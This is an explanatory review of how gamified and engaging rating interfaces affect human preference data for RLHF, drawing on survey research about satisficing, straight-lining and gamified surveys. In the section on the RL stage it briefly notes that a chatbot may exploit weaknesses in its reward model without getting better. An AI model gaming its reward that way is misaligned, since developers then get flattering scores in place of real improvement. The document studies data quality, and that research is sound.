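# How engaging interfaces affect the human preference data used to align AI

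## How preference data is collected and how interfaces keep raters interested

Preference data records people's judgments about AI outputs, usually which of two answers is better. Companies that build chatbots and image generators train their models partly on this data, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity, because people can tell a better answer from a worse one far more easily than they can write a good one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) counts this among the main reasons preference data works so well.

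A rater is anyone who supplies preference judgments, such as a paid annotator, a volunteer, a game player or a chatbot user who taps a thumbs-up. Rating hundreds of similar pairs is dull, and many raters are unpaid, so designers add engagement features, which are additions that attract people to the task or keep them at it. These include gamification, the use of game elements in a task that is not a game, as well as features unrelated to games, such as a one-tap choice or free use of an expensive model. Any of them may change who answers, how carefully they read and what they choose, and such changes affect what a model learns from the answers.

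### From a click to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In the example, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that it is wise to check a recent source.

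When a rater picks one of two answers, the database records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. The rater may have known a relevant fact (for example, that Zuma left office in 2018), liked a caveat, assumed the longer answer was more careful, or clicked on whichever answer was nearer the cursor. Some interfaces ask for more than a simple choice. An early one at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced the result to a binary label for training.

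Next the developers build a reward model, which gives any answer a score predicting how much people would like it. They take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust it until its scores fit the stored choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 50% of the time. If A scores 0.85 higher than B, then exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and 1/1.43 is about 0.70, so the prediction is about 70%. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only the gap. The gap can also be estimated from raters' choices. If 70 raters in 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is the natural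 logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. When A scores 0.85 higher than B, the penalty is 0.36 if the rater clicks A and 1.21 if the rater clicks B, so an unexpected click changes the scores more than an expected one. The penalty is the same whether the unexpected click came from an expert or from someone who had stopped reading.

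In the last stage, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards the kinds of answer that score well. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts away from its starting version. Liu and colleagues warn that the chatbot may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly, but they still depend on the same clicks.

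AI systems now supply many of the judgments that people used to supply. Academic work finds that this synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data, according to Lambert, but the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Human data also becomes less useful as models change, because labels help most when they concern answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Laboratories therefore want new data for each round of training, which makes raters who return much more useful than those who take part only once.

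### Where the labels come from

In the arrangement Lambert describes, a laboratory contracts with a data vendor for labels from annotators who earn a wage. The two sides agree on long written instructions that cover many corner cases, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000.

Few academic groups can afford that, and several have turned to volunteers instead. *RoFT* (2020) describes a website where visitors guess the point at which a text passes from human to machine writing. Its designers wanted people to keep coming without payment, because crowd platforms cost too much for large studies. *The KIT Motion-Language Dataset* (2016) relied entirely on volunteers to describe human movements in words. OpenAssistant is the biggest volunteer effort aimed at a chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues,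 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, writing prompts and replies, labelling them and ranking competing replies. In return, they got points, a place on a leaderboard and a share in a public project. A small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the data. *Aya Dataset* (2024) comes from a similar volunteer project across many languages. Its contributors wrote and corrected example answers rather than choosing between pairs, so it is not preference data in the narrow sense, but it documents its engagement features in unusual detail.

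Public voting sites let raters use AI models and compare their answers. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and presses one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a public ranking of models. Arena also shares some of the feedback with model developers to help them build better models, according to its *How It Works* page. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. It also quoted Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, as saying that the service competes "for the same dollar" as the labelling firms Mercor, Surge and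 Scale AI.

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app that generates images from a user's description and asks in return which of two the user prefers. They consider these choices better evidence than those of paid annotators, who have to guess what picture the user had in mind.

Companies also collect preferences through buttons inside ordinary products. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked them to choose one, many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and image generators such as Midjourney present several pictures and record which one the user selects. Users receive nothing extra for this feedback. Depending on the product, the company may train on it or only use it to compare models. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen on which the two answers hardly differ in content, so a click on either one carries little information.

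### The engagement features and their aims

Midjourney also runs a separate page for rating images. *Earn Free Hours*, an older help page, asks subscribers to click on whichever image of a pair they like most, and *Complete Tasks* offers the day's top 2,000 raters an extra hour of fast image generation. The list below compares these features with those of the other projects.

| Feature | Instance | Main aim |
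|---|---|---|
| Free use of a service | Arena offers free access to leading AI models | Sign-ups |
| Early access | Arena's *FAQ* promises unreleased models under code names | Sign-ups |
| Easier registration | *Aya Dataset*: sign-in with a Google account | Sign-ups |
| One-click choice | Midjourney: click on the preferred image | Number of labels |
| Points | *RoFT*: five points for finding the exact boundary | Number of labels |
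| Leaderboards | Kilcher and colleagues: daily, weekly, monthly and all-time rankings | Number of labels |
| Gifts at milestones | *Aya Dataset*: certificates and clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions | Number of labels |
| Prize for the busiest | Midjourney: a fast hour for the day's top 2,000 | Number of labels |
| Levels | *The KIT Motion-Language Dataset*: levels in place of a bare count, which made progress feel slow | Time spent |
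| Instant result | Kirstain and colleagues: a new image replaces the rejected one at once | Time spent |
| Reveal | Arena: the models' names appear right after the vote | Time spent |
| Shared goals | *Aya Dataset*: sprints, and a daily message with totals and days remaining | Time spent |
| Score from other raters | Kilcher and colleagues: extra points if others rank a reply highly | Care |

The academic projects mostly explain what they wanted from a feature, but Arena and Midjourney mostly do not, so their aims are inferred here from what the features reward.

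Few of these features reward care directly. *RoFT* does reward correct guesses, but it reports that the only way to climb its leaderboard is to do more annotations. *Aya Dataset* ranked its volunteers with a score meant to correct for this. The score takes a contributor's average peer rating on a scale of one to five, subtracts three, with a minimum of zero, and multiplies the result by their number of corrections. It then adds their number of original contributions multiplied by the share that reviewers approved. Someone with 100 corrections at an average of 4.2, and 50 originals with 80% approval, scores 120 + 40 = 160. If the average falls to 3, the corrections count for nothing and the score drops to 40. Quality therefore affects the score a lot, but at any fixed quality, doubling the output still doubles the score.

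Midjourney gave raters free GPU hours based only on how many ratings they submitted. In an undated notice, *Halting free-gpu rewards*, it said it was stopping them because of "extensive automation / abuse", which it put at perhaps as much as 50%, and would try relying on "altruism and fun". It later brought the free hours back.

An interface can please raters without harming the data. While piloting their app, Kirstain and colleagues tried three layouts: four images without a tie option, two images without one, and two images with one. The third did best on both user engagement and agreement between raters. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, since people can agree because they share a bad habit, but in this case the more engaging layout did not produce noisier labels.

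In this field, "engagement" can mean a rater's interest in the rating task or a user's interest in an AI's answers. When Kilcher and colleagues write that ranking helps to identify the most "engaging" replies, they mean the answers, while their points and levels are features of the task. A task with a leaderboard can be exciting even if the answers are dull. The two kinds of engagement are hard to separate on a site such as Arena, where the visitor is both rater and user and the answers are a large part of the fun.

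### Random and directional error

Some wrong labels matter more than others. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters would choose answer A after reading both answers, and 30 would choose B. If a representative 20 of them flip a coin instead of reading, the expected count becomes 66 to 34. If 50 of them do, it becomes 60 to 40. This random error shrinks A's lead, but A stays ahead, and with enough votes the right order will be clear.

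Suppose instead that raters who stop reading always click on the longer answer, and that B is longer. If 20 of the 100 raters do this, A wins 56 to 44. If 50 do, B wins 65 to 35. Collecting a million more votes in the same way would only make the wrong result look more certain. This is directional error, which consistently pushes votes one way, so more data does not average it out.

Interface design can sometimes turn a systematic bias into random error. If hurried raters favour the answer on the left, a site can randomly swap the answers' positions so that the error falls evenly on both. This doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, because an answer is the same length on either side. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data, including those towards long answers, certain formatting and flattery.

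*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that errors in real preference data lean in particular directions. It found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These large shifts do not show that the interface caused the inconsistency, and removing raters also changes whose opinions are counted.

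The interface's contribution is harder to determine. In the edition of 29 November 2026, Lambert still calls interface design "more of an art than a science", saying that researchers have not studied well how subtle changes affect the way people interact with a model, and still lists how to measure an interface's effect on the data as an open question. That is fair for subtle changes and for chatbots, but related experiments exist. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, describe one by Kern and colleagues, who asked people to label tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Some labellers answered both questions on one screen and others on two. Those using two screens labelled more tweets as hate speech and more as offensive, and models trained on their labels performed better on several measures.

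Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, went further and deliberately tried to steer raters. Their participants compared short stretches of play in a simple driving game with known rewards of minus one for each move, plus one for a coin and plus fifty for the goal. Showing people figures calculated from those rewards, or training them to judge by a particular rule, brought their stated preferences close to the rule the experimenters had picked. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect, though not for every rule. The game's rewards stayed the same throughout, so the interventions changed only how people expressed their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that developers of language models commonly assume the interface either does not matter or is already good enough to draw out stable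 preferences.

Neither experiment tested points, prizes or other features meant to be fun. Survey research has studied for longer what people do when a task bores or rushes them. Eckman and colleagues observe that a labelling screen often looks much like a web survey, in that it presents a prompt and a few closed answer choices to a person who may take shortcuts to get through them.

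## How people answer with less effort than a question needs

Survey researchers call such shortcuts satisficing, which means giving an answer good enough to move on instead of doing the thinking the question requires. The economist Herbert Simon used the word in the 1950s for settling on a satisfactory solution when the best one would take too much searching. The psychologist Jon Krosnick turned the idea into a theory of survey answers in 1991 and restated it in *Survey Research* (1999), a review of the field.

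In this theory, a careful answer takes four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines that information into a judgment, and reports the judgment by choosing one of the options. Suppose a rater must pick the more helpful of two chatbot answers about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The rater decides what "helpful" covers, reads both answers and recalls what they know about food safety. One answer is curt but correct, while the other is friendly but overstates how long the rice is safe to eat, so the rater weighs safety against tone before choosing. Much of the relevant information is on the screen, so the rater can read some of what a survey respondent would have to recall.

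In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps but do each one less thoroughly. The rater skims both answers, remembers one thing about rice and clicks. In strong satisficing, people skip the memory search and the judgment. They glance at the question and look for a cue that points to an answer they could easily defend. If they find none, they choose arbitrarily. Krosnick treats careful answering and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum, with most shortcuts in between.

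### What makes people take shortcuts

According to the theory, people are more likely to satisfice when the task is harder and when they are less able or less motivated. Confusing wording and distractions, for example, make a task harder. Ability includes practice at thinking about the topic, so a programmer might easily judge two pieces of code but struggle to judge two poems. Motivation depends on whether people enjoy thinking, care about the topic and believe the results will be useful, and on how tired they are.

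The studies that Krosnick reviews give fairly good evidence that people generally take more shortcuts when questions are hard, when they have weaker cognitive skills and when they are tired. Caring about the topic made less difference than the theory predicts. In an early test, Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, asked American adults how important various qualities are in a child. They expected parents to answer more carefully than people without children, but found no significant difference. Being a parent is only a rough sign of caring about the question, but Krosnick's review reports similar null results for two other kinds of shortcut. An interesting subject may therefore attract people to a task without making them answer more carefully.

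Fatigue also differs between labelling and surveys, because a survey ends when the questions run out, whereas labellers often work through a long series of similar items until they choose to stop, as Eckman and colleagues point out. They cite a study by Beck and colleagues in which labellers flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive later in the sequence. The study's design could not show why. The labellers may have got tired, learned the task better, or seen so many hateful tweets that milder ones no longer stood out.

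### What the shortcuts look like

One common shortcut is to take the first acceptable option. People reading a list start at the top and tend to look for reasons in favour of whatever they are considering. Most options on a questionnaire are reasonable, so readers soon find one that will do. In every study in Krosnick's review where the order of a written list made a difference, people were more likely to choose an option when it came early. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people are usually more likely to choose the last ones, because those are still fresh in memory.

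People also save effort by agreeing with whatever a question asserts. Averaged over seven studies, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its opposite, while only 10% disagreed with both. Some respondents also learn to falsely answer "no" when a "yes" brings up follow-up questions. A chatbot that asks for a written explanation after every thumbs-down could similarly teach its users to avoid giving one, although that is a guess from the survey findings.

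Speeding means answering faster than a careful reader plausibly could. A short response time alone is weak evidence of low effort, since someone who already has an opinion also answers quickly, but speeding tends to accompany other shortcuts. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, found that people who sped more often also gave more rows of identical answers, and the link was particularly strong among less educated respondents.

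People can also choose a safe answer, such as "don't know" or the middle of a scale. Survey designers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. It makes people less likely to give opinions on obscure or fictitious subjects, but it also lets everyone else avoid the effort of answering. Krosnick, Holbrook, Berent and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of no opinion response options on data quality*, examined nine experiments from three household surveys. The option attracted people with less education and people who put little effort into answering, and more of them chose it later in the survey. Leaving it out did not make people's answers less consistent over time. Some people put in so little effort that they answer at random.

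### Measuring straight-lining in a grid

Straight-lining means giving the same answer to every item in a set regardless of content. It is easy to do when a survey presents many statements in a grid with one shared scale. Krosnick and Alwin's respondents rated thirteen qualities, such as honesty and good manners, on a five-point scale of importance. Almost 10% gave all thirteen the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two.

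These answers affected the study's conclusions. Earlier research had found that parents who value obedience tend to value independence less. In the full sample, the correlation between the two was only −0.12, but it strengthened to as much as −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed the people whose ratings varied least. Removing people who rate everything alike tends to make any trade-off look sharper, which may explain part of this change.

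An invented example shows how researchers detect straight-lining. Four people rate their agreement with four statements about a chatbot's answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): it was clear, it was accurate, it was useful, and it was confusing. The last statement is reverse-worded, so agreeing with it criticizes the answer instead of praising it.

| Rater | Clear | Accurate | Useful | Confusing | Longest identical run | Standard deviation |
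|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Chloe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.73 |

The last two columns show common measures of straight-lining. The longest run is the largest number of identical answers a person gave in a row, and the standard deviation measures how much their answers vary, with zero meaning they are all the same. Ben strongly agreed that the answer was both clear and confusing, so he probably wasn't reading. Dev gave the same three top marks but, consistently, strongly disagreed that the answer was confusing. Without that reverse-worded item, Ben's and Dev's answers would be identical. Chloe may have stopped reading, or she may have found the answer middling in every way. The reverse-worded item doesn't help here because 3 is the middle in both directions.

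Identical answers can therefore be sincere. *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining* (Reuning and Plutzer, 2020) gives the example of a teenager who has never been bullied and should answer "never" to every question about bullying. Reuning and Plutzer also simulated 1,000 respondents who all answered five questions about life satisfaction carefully, and repeated the simulation 500 times. On average, 7.3% of these respondents straight-lined, meaning they gave five identical answers. The figure rose to 16.3% when the simulated questions measured satisfaction more accurately, because each answer then followed the person's true level of satisfaction more closely. In the real survey that the simulation imitated, 16.4% straight-lined.

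In the simulation, rewording one of the five questions in the opposite direction removed 98% of the sincere straight-lining. Reuning and Plutzer also showed that mistakenly deleting sincere straight-liners shrank the estimated effect of discrimination on life satisfaction by 13% to 24%. Real surveys also suggest that much straight-lining is sincere. In *Straightlining in Web survey panels over time* (2015), Schonlau and Toepoel studied Dutch panels whose members answer surveys repeatedly. They found straight-lining in 15% to 40% of cases where identical answers were plausible, and at first in under 2% of cases where they were not.

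Researchers have to decide how much repetition is too much. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* flagged social media users who gave 16 or more identical answers in a row out of 64, a cut-off based on how the other respondents answered. *Strategies and Lessons Learned During Cleaning of Data From Research Panel Participants* looked only for repeated answers at the extremes of the scale, since few people would strongly agree both that vaccines are generally safe and that they are dangerous. That rule spares people like Chloe but misses anyone who keeps choosing a middle answer. *From Willingness to Practice* (2026), a survey of primary teachers, suggests that most people who repeat one answer throughout can fall into this group, since 29 of its 341 respondents gave the same answer to all 42 items and 27 of those 29 chose the midpoint.

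### Shortcuts when comparing two AI answers

Choosing between two answers prevents one form of straight-lining, because a rater cannot give both top marks. Survey research suggests this is an advantage. People enjoy rating items separately more than ranking them, and rating is faster, but Krosnick concludes from several studies that rankings give better data. When researchers removed the people who had rated everything alike, the ratings became as valid as the rankings, so the ratings had been worse mainly because they allowed this shortcut.

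Comparisons leave room for other shortcuts, however. The table gives the likely equivalents of the survey behaviours.

| In a survey | When comparing two AI answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Choosing the first answer after barely reading the second | Inference |
| Straight-lining | Clicking on the same side every time | Inference |
| Choosing whatever is easy to defend | Picking the longer or better formatted answer | Inference |
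| Retreating to "don't know" or a midpoint | Always choosing "tie" | Inference, with related evidence from annotation |
| Considering only some of several options | Judging several qualities on one screen and overlooking some | Evidence from annotation of tweets |

The last row has the best support. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, labellers found more hate speech and offensive language when each question had its own screen. This matches a long-standing survey result. People told to tick everything that applies often pick one or two reasonable options and barely look at the rest, whereas separate yes-or-no questions make them consider each option. Asking raters to judge accuracy, tone and safety on one screen could cause the same problem, although the experiment did not involve chatbot answers.

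The closest evidence on whether raters choose "tie" to save effort is reassuring. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment that offered half of the labellers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study, labellers marked themselves as uncertain more often on some kinds of text, and a model trained for the same task also struggled with those texts, so the labellers' uncertainty was informative. But "tie" is not quite the same as "don't know", because a rater who has read both answers carefully may find them equally good, and "tie" is then the correct label.

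Raters who make less effort may plausibly rely more on length and formatting, but the evidence for this is indirect. Length and formatting are visible at a glance, and either gives a rater who skips the judgment step a defensible reason to choose an answer. Preference data does lean towards long answers, as the previous section noted, but this doesn't show that raters were satisficing, because some people read both answers to the end and still prefer the one with more detail. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary raters' effort and see whether their preference for length changed.

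### When there is no settled opinion to report

Some unreliable answers come from people who are trying hard. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no stable opinion. When someone answers a question they have no opinion on, researchers call the answer a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

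Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data also contains non-attitudes, answers that don't reflect a stable view. They cite a rater who scored the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They think people can probably form a stable view when one answer is clearly better, but expect more non-attitudes when raters judge abstract or value-laden qualities, such as political neutrality or whether emotional support is appropriate.

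In other cases people reach a real judgment, but form it only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995 as the construction of preference. People rarely have a complete ranking of their options in mind, so they build a preference from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The result can depend on how the question is asked. People may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score, or react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. Zaller and Feldman (1992) explained changeable political opinions in a similar way, arguing that most people answer from the ideas "at the top of their heads".

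Both problems can arise even when raters are careful. A rater can read every word of two answers about a political dispute and still have no view on which is more neutral. Another can think hard about whether a cautious reply is balanced or evasive, and reach a different conclusion a week later. Carelessness may explain some of the inconsistency in preference data, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, which are items that people are unlikely to answer as instructed unless they have read the text.

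Whether a rater has a weak preference or none at all affects what developers should do with the label. A rater who would choose answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula can represent as a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. A rater with a non-attitude has no preference to estimate, however many times they answer. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, and researchers can also be too quick to assume that an opinion is missing. Krosnick notes that when survey researchers press people who first said they had no opinion, the answers they get are valid and predict other things about those people.

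### What the theory predicts for engagement features

In satisficing theory, motivation means willingness to do the thinking a question needs. An engagement feature may make a rater more willing to keep rating without making them more willing to think. Someone who wants to see the next pair of images, or collect ten more points, has a reason to finish the current comparison but not necessarily to think about it.

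Interfaces can make people more careful. In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad and colleagues (2017) showed people who answered too fast a message asking them to take their time. Across six experiments, the message reduced speeding on later questions, and it also reduced later straight-lining. According to Eckman and colleagues, it did not make people abandon the survey. A game could give similar feedback, although this message was not meant to be fun. Features that convince raters their answers will be useful might also help, since Krosnick lists that belief as a source of motivation.

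Keeping raters longer has less certain effects. Practice may make them better at the task, which would reduce satisficing, but tiredness would increase it. Schonlau and Toepoel found that straight-lining rose with experience on a survey panel for at least three years, so projects that depend on the same raters coming back may see the same rise. Their study followed panel members over time and did not test an engagement feature, so we can't infer from it what a particular game or reward would do.

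According to the theory, engagement features should improve preference data when they make raters want to answer well, and harm it when they only make raters want to continue. The number of labels may rise in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

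## What experiments with entertaining surveys found

Survey researchers test the effects of an entertaining design by giving different versions of a questionnaire to different people. If they assign the versions at random, the groups should differ only by chance, so a large difference in how they respond probably comes from the design. Most of these experiments added avatars, stories, pictures or casual wording to ordinary surveys. They offer only indirect evidence about preference data because they did not have people compare chatbot answers.

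People may enjoy an entertaining survey more, be more likely to finish it, pay closer attention, or give different answers. A design can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. *A review of issues in gamified surveys* (Keusch and Zhang, 2017) found that most studies reported positive effects on how people felt, such as more fun, interest or satisfaction. The effects on behavior, including whether people finished, skipped questions or gave low-effort answers, were less clear.

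### Enjoyment and completion

At a 2011 conference, the research agency Market Strategies International presented an experiment with four versions of an online survey about energy. In *All fun and games*, Downes-Le Guin, Mechling and colleagues report randomly assigning each respondent to plain text, a version with decorative visuals, a "functionally visual" version in which the graphics were part of how the questions worked, or a game. Players created an avatar and crossed a fantasy world by answering questions and collecting swords and shields, according to Research Live's *The rules of the game*. Respondents found the game and the functionally visual version more enjoyable, and more of them called these versions interesting, easy and quick, even though they took longer, but the game did not reduce satisficing.

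Fewer people finished the game, but accounts disagree about how many. Research Live reported a completion rate below 60%, compared with more than 90% for every other version. *Gamified online surveys* (Aubert, Scheidegger and Schmid, 2023) cites the later journal article for rates of 72% and 93%. *Increasing survey engagement through gamification and the use of mobile devices* (Ackehurst and Polvere, 2016) gives two possible reasons from that article: the game took time to load, and people had to read an introductory story. Both would put people off before they had played much.

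The researchers asked about enjoyment at the end of the survey, so people who quit early could not answer. This can make a game look more popular than it is. Suppose 70 of 100 people would rate a game 4 out of 5 and the other 30 would rate it 2, for an average of 3.4. If 25 of those 30 leave before the end, the average among those who remain rises to about 3.9, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The result for the functionally visual version is more trustworthy because more than 90% of its respondents finished the survey.

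Games can also lead people to answer more questions than they have to. *Effects of gamification on participation and data quality* (Cechanowicz, Gutwin and colleagues, 2013) compared three gamified versions of a market research survey with the industry's standard version, using more than 600 participants. CommerceLab's *From pay to play* (2013) describes the games. In one, people guessed a brand as pieces of its poster or logo slowly appeared. In others, they matched slogans with companies or took a five-second quiz. Participants earned their payment by answering one question and could then continue for as long as they were having fun. Those who got the game elements were willing to answer more questions.

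This result is compatible with the high drop-out from the energy survey. To count as finishing that survey, people had to get through an introduction and a fixed questionnaire, whereas in this study they could stop after one question without losing anything. A game may drive some people away at the start and hold others for longer. Public voting sites such as Arena are closer to this study than to the energy survey, since visitors can choose how many times to vote.

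Among children, turning a survey into a game made little difference to completion. NeoAcademic's *Gamifying Surveys to Increase Completion Rate and Data Quality*, a blog post, summarizes a 2014 experiment by Mavletova with 1,050 Russian children and adolescents aged 7 to 15. Each took a text survey, a visual version with graphics and slider bars, or a game in which they travelled through Antarctica and told penguins about themselves to get home, with mini-games between sections. On computers, dropout was about the same for all three versions. On mobile devices, the fewest children dropped out of the game and the most dropped out of the text survey, but only 136 children used a mobile device, or about 45 per version if split evenly. The game took 19.4 minutes on average and the text survey 13.9, but children in both groups felt they had spent about the same amount of time.

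Adding a game to a survey does not always make it more enjoyable. In *Gamifying quantitative face-to-face interviews in rural India*, Aubert and Friedrich (2021) added a jigsaw puzzle to long interviews about latrine use. Interviewers handed 1,124 randomly chosen people a new piece after each section, and interviewed another 142 without the puzzle. In a pilot, most people had seemed to enjoy the puzzle, and the interviewers thought it was very well received. In the full trial, people who got the puzzle did not find the interview any more enjoyable or useful, or any less time-consuming, than people who didn't.

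The average may hide opposite reactions. The interviewers judged that 177 people could not manage the puzzle, and these people enjoyed the interview less than the control group did, by 0.07 on a scale from zero to one. The 947 who could manage it enjoyed the interview more than the control group did, by 0.04. This comparison is weaker than the main one because puzzle ability was not randomly assigned, and people who struggle with a jigsaw may also find a long interview harder.

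### Attention

In Mavletova's experiment, 11.4% of the children who took the text survey straight-lined, compared with 2.8% for the visual version and 3.2% for the game. The text group also chose middle answers more often. Since the visual version did as well as the game, the story and mini-games probably added little. The improvement may not have come from closer reading. Repeating an answer may take more effort with sliders than with a column of buttons, and the children's answers to open questions were similar in length and detail across the three versions.

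Triantoro, Benbunan-Fich and Gopal report in *Personality and Games* that a game raised both enjoyment and attention. They gave 694 American college students a personality test in two forms, an ordinary survey and a game with an avatar, animation, a timer and points. Every student took both in random order, but the analysis used only the form each student took first. The students rated their own attention, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether they had read the questions. The game also had only 15 personality questions, compared with 44 in the ordinary survey, and this may have made it easier for students to concentrate.

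The result also depends heavily on the statistical model. In a simple comparison, enjoyment and attention were almost the same in the two groups. The paper's table of correlations gives only 0.029 between getting the game and enjoyment, and 0.036 between getting the game and attention, where zero means no relationship. The clear positive effects come from a model that also includes the students' personality traits and how those traits changed their response to the game.

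Suleymanov and Lebedev (2024) tested a much lighter change on 128 students in a laboratory, adding emojis to the rating scales and motivating memes between sets of questions. The group with emojis and memes paid more attention, but the quality of its data was no different. Measures of mental effort conflicted. Changes in pupil size indicated that the emoji group was working harder, while the students' own ratings, mouse movements and completion times indicated that the other group was.

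Casual, friendly wording is an easier way to make a task pleasant, but it may lead people to read less carefully. August and Reinecke (2019), in *Pay Attention, Please*, tested this with 369 people, some paid and some volunteers, who solved visual puzzles to find out their "problem solving score". One group read formal instructions and the other read casual instructions of similar length. The attention check was a sentence on a break screen with an instruction to click the sentence's last word. In the formal group, 31.0% of people did so, compared with 22.7% in the casual group.

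The paper describes this as an improvement of around 10%, but the gap is about eight percentage points. That gap alone isn't conclusive, because one at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if wording had no effect. The difference became statistically significant when August and Reinecke adjusted for age, gender, education, recruitment site and whether people came from an English-speaking country. They suggest that formal language may be clearer, or that people associate it with higher-stakes situations.

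Formal wording did not affect how many people dropped out, how long they took or how many puzzles they solved. The break screen contained little that people needed for the puzzles, so skipping it mattered little. Skipping the instructions for a labelling task could matter more, because they often explain what raters should count as a better answer.

### A game for collecting preferences

Aubert and colleagues ran the experiment closest to collecting preference data, since they asked people what they wanted and how they would trade one aim against another. Their survey was about wastewater management in rural Switzerland. Respondents read about ten objectives and six ways of managing wastewater, none of which could achieve every objective. They then weighted each objective by how much it mattered to them.

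Some of these weights came from the swing method, a standard technique in decision analysis. The respondent imagines a plan that does as badly as possible on every objective and chooses which objective they would most want to improve. They then score improvements in the other objectives against that one. The task is repetitive, and the whole survey took an estimated 45 to 60 minutes, so it was a good candidate for gamification.

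The game cast each respondent as a candidate for mayor in the fictional town of New Waterton. After a wastewater scandal in a neighbouring town, voters wanted to know where the candidates stood. The player chose an avatar, talked to a journalist and an engineer, and met ten citizens who each argued for one objective. The citizens then questioned the player in a bar, and the player's replies supplied the weights. Every player won the election. The plain version gave the same information without a story.

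The experiment compared four versions of the survey, which had only the game, only a feature called a learning loop, both, or neither. The loop measured people's weights by two methods, showed them any inconsistency and asked them to resolve it. The counts below come from the paper, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Version | Started | Finished | Share who finished | Finishers removed for straight-lining or speeding |
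|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 431 | 224 | 52% | 21 (9%) |
| Plain with learning loop | 614 | 243 | 40% | 24 (10%) |
| Game | 571 | 209 | 37% | 19 (9%) |
| Game with learning loop | 830 | 205 | 25% | 32 (16%) |

Removing the careless respondents left 785 people. Of those who started a plain version, 45% finished it, compared with 30% of those who started the game. Some people told the researchers that choosing an avatar and a name confused them and seemed "unsafe and not serious". They had expected a survey about a public decision and thought they were being asked to register for something.

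The game itself does not explain all of the drop in completion, though. Its server crashed during data collection, which stopped some people from continuing. The researchers also ran the plain versions in March and April 2021 and the gamified ones in October and November, so people were not randomly assigned to the game, even though the study is laid out like a randomized experiment. Differences in the season, the news or the people available may have affected the results. The market research company let each person take part only once, so its keenest members may already have taken part in the spring. The comparison between versions with and without the learning loop is fairer, because they ran in the same months, and the loop lowered completion in both periods.

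The game did not clearly make people more careful. Among those who finished, Aubert and colleagues removed 45 of 467 people (9.6%) from the plain versions for straight-lining or speeding, and 51 of 414 (12.3%) from the gamified ones. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Most of it comes from the game with the learning loop, which also had the highest dropout rate.

The effects on enjoyment were small too. On average, people rated most aspects of the experience as neutral. The game made the survey feel slightly more playful and sociable, while the learning loop made it feel more challenging, by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Together, the two features explained only 1% to 5% of the variation in people's ratings. Only people who stayed to the end gave ratings, so the results may make the game look more enjoyable than it was.

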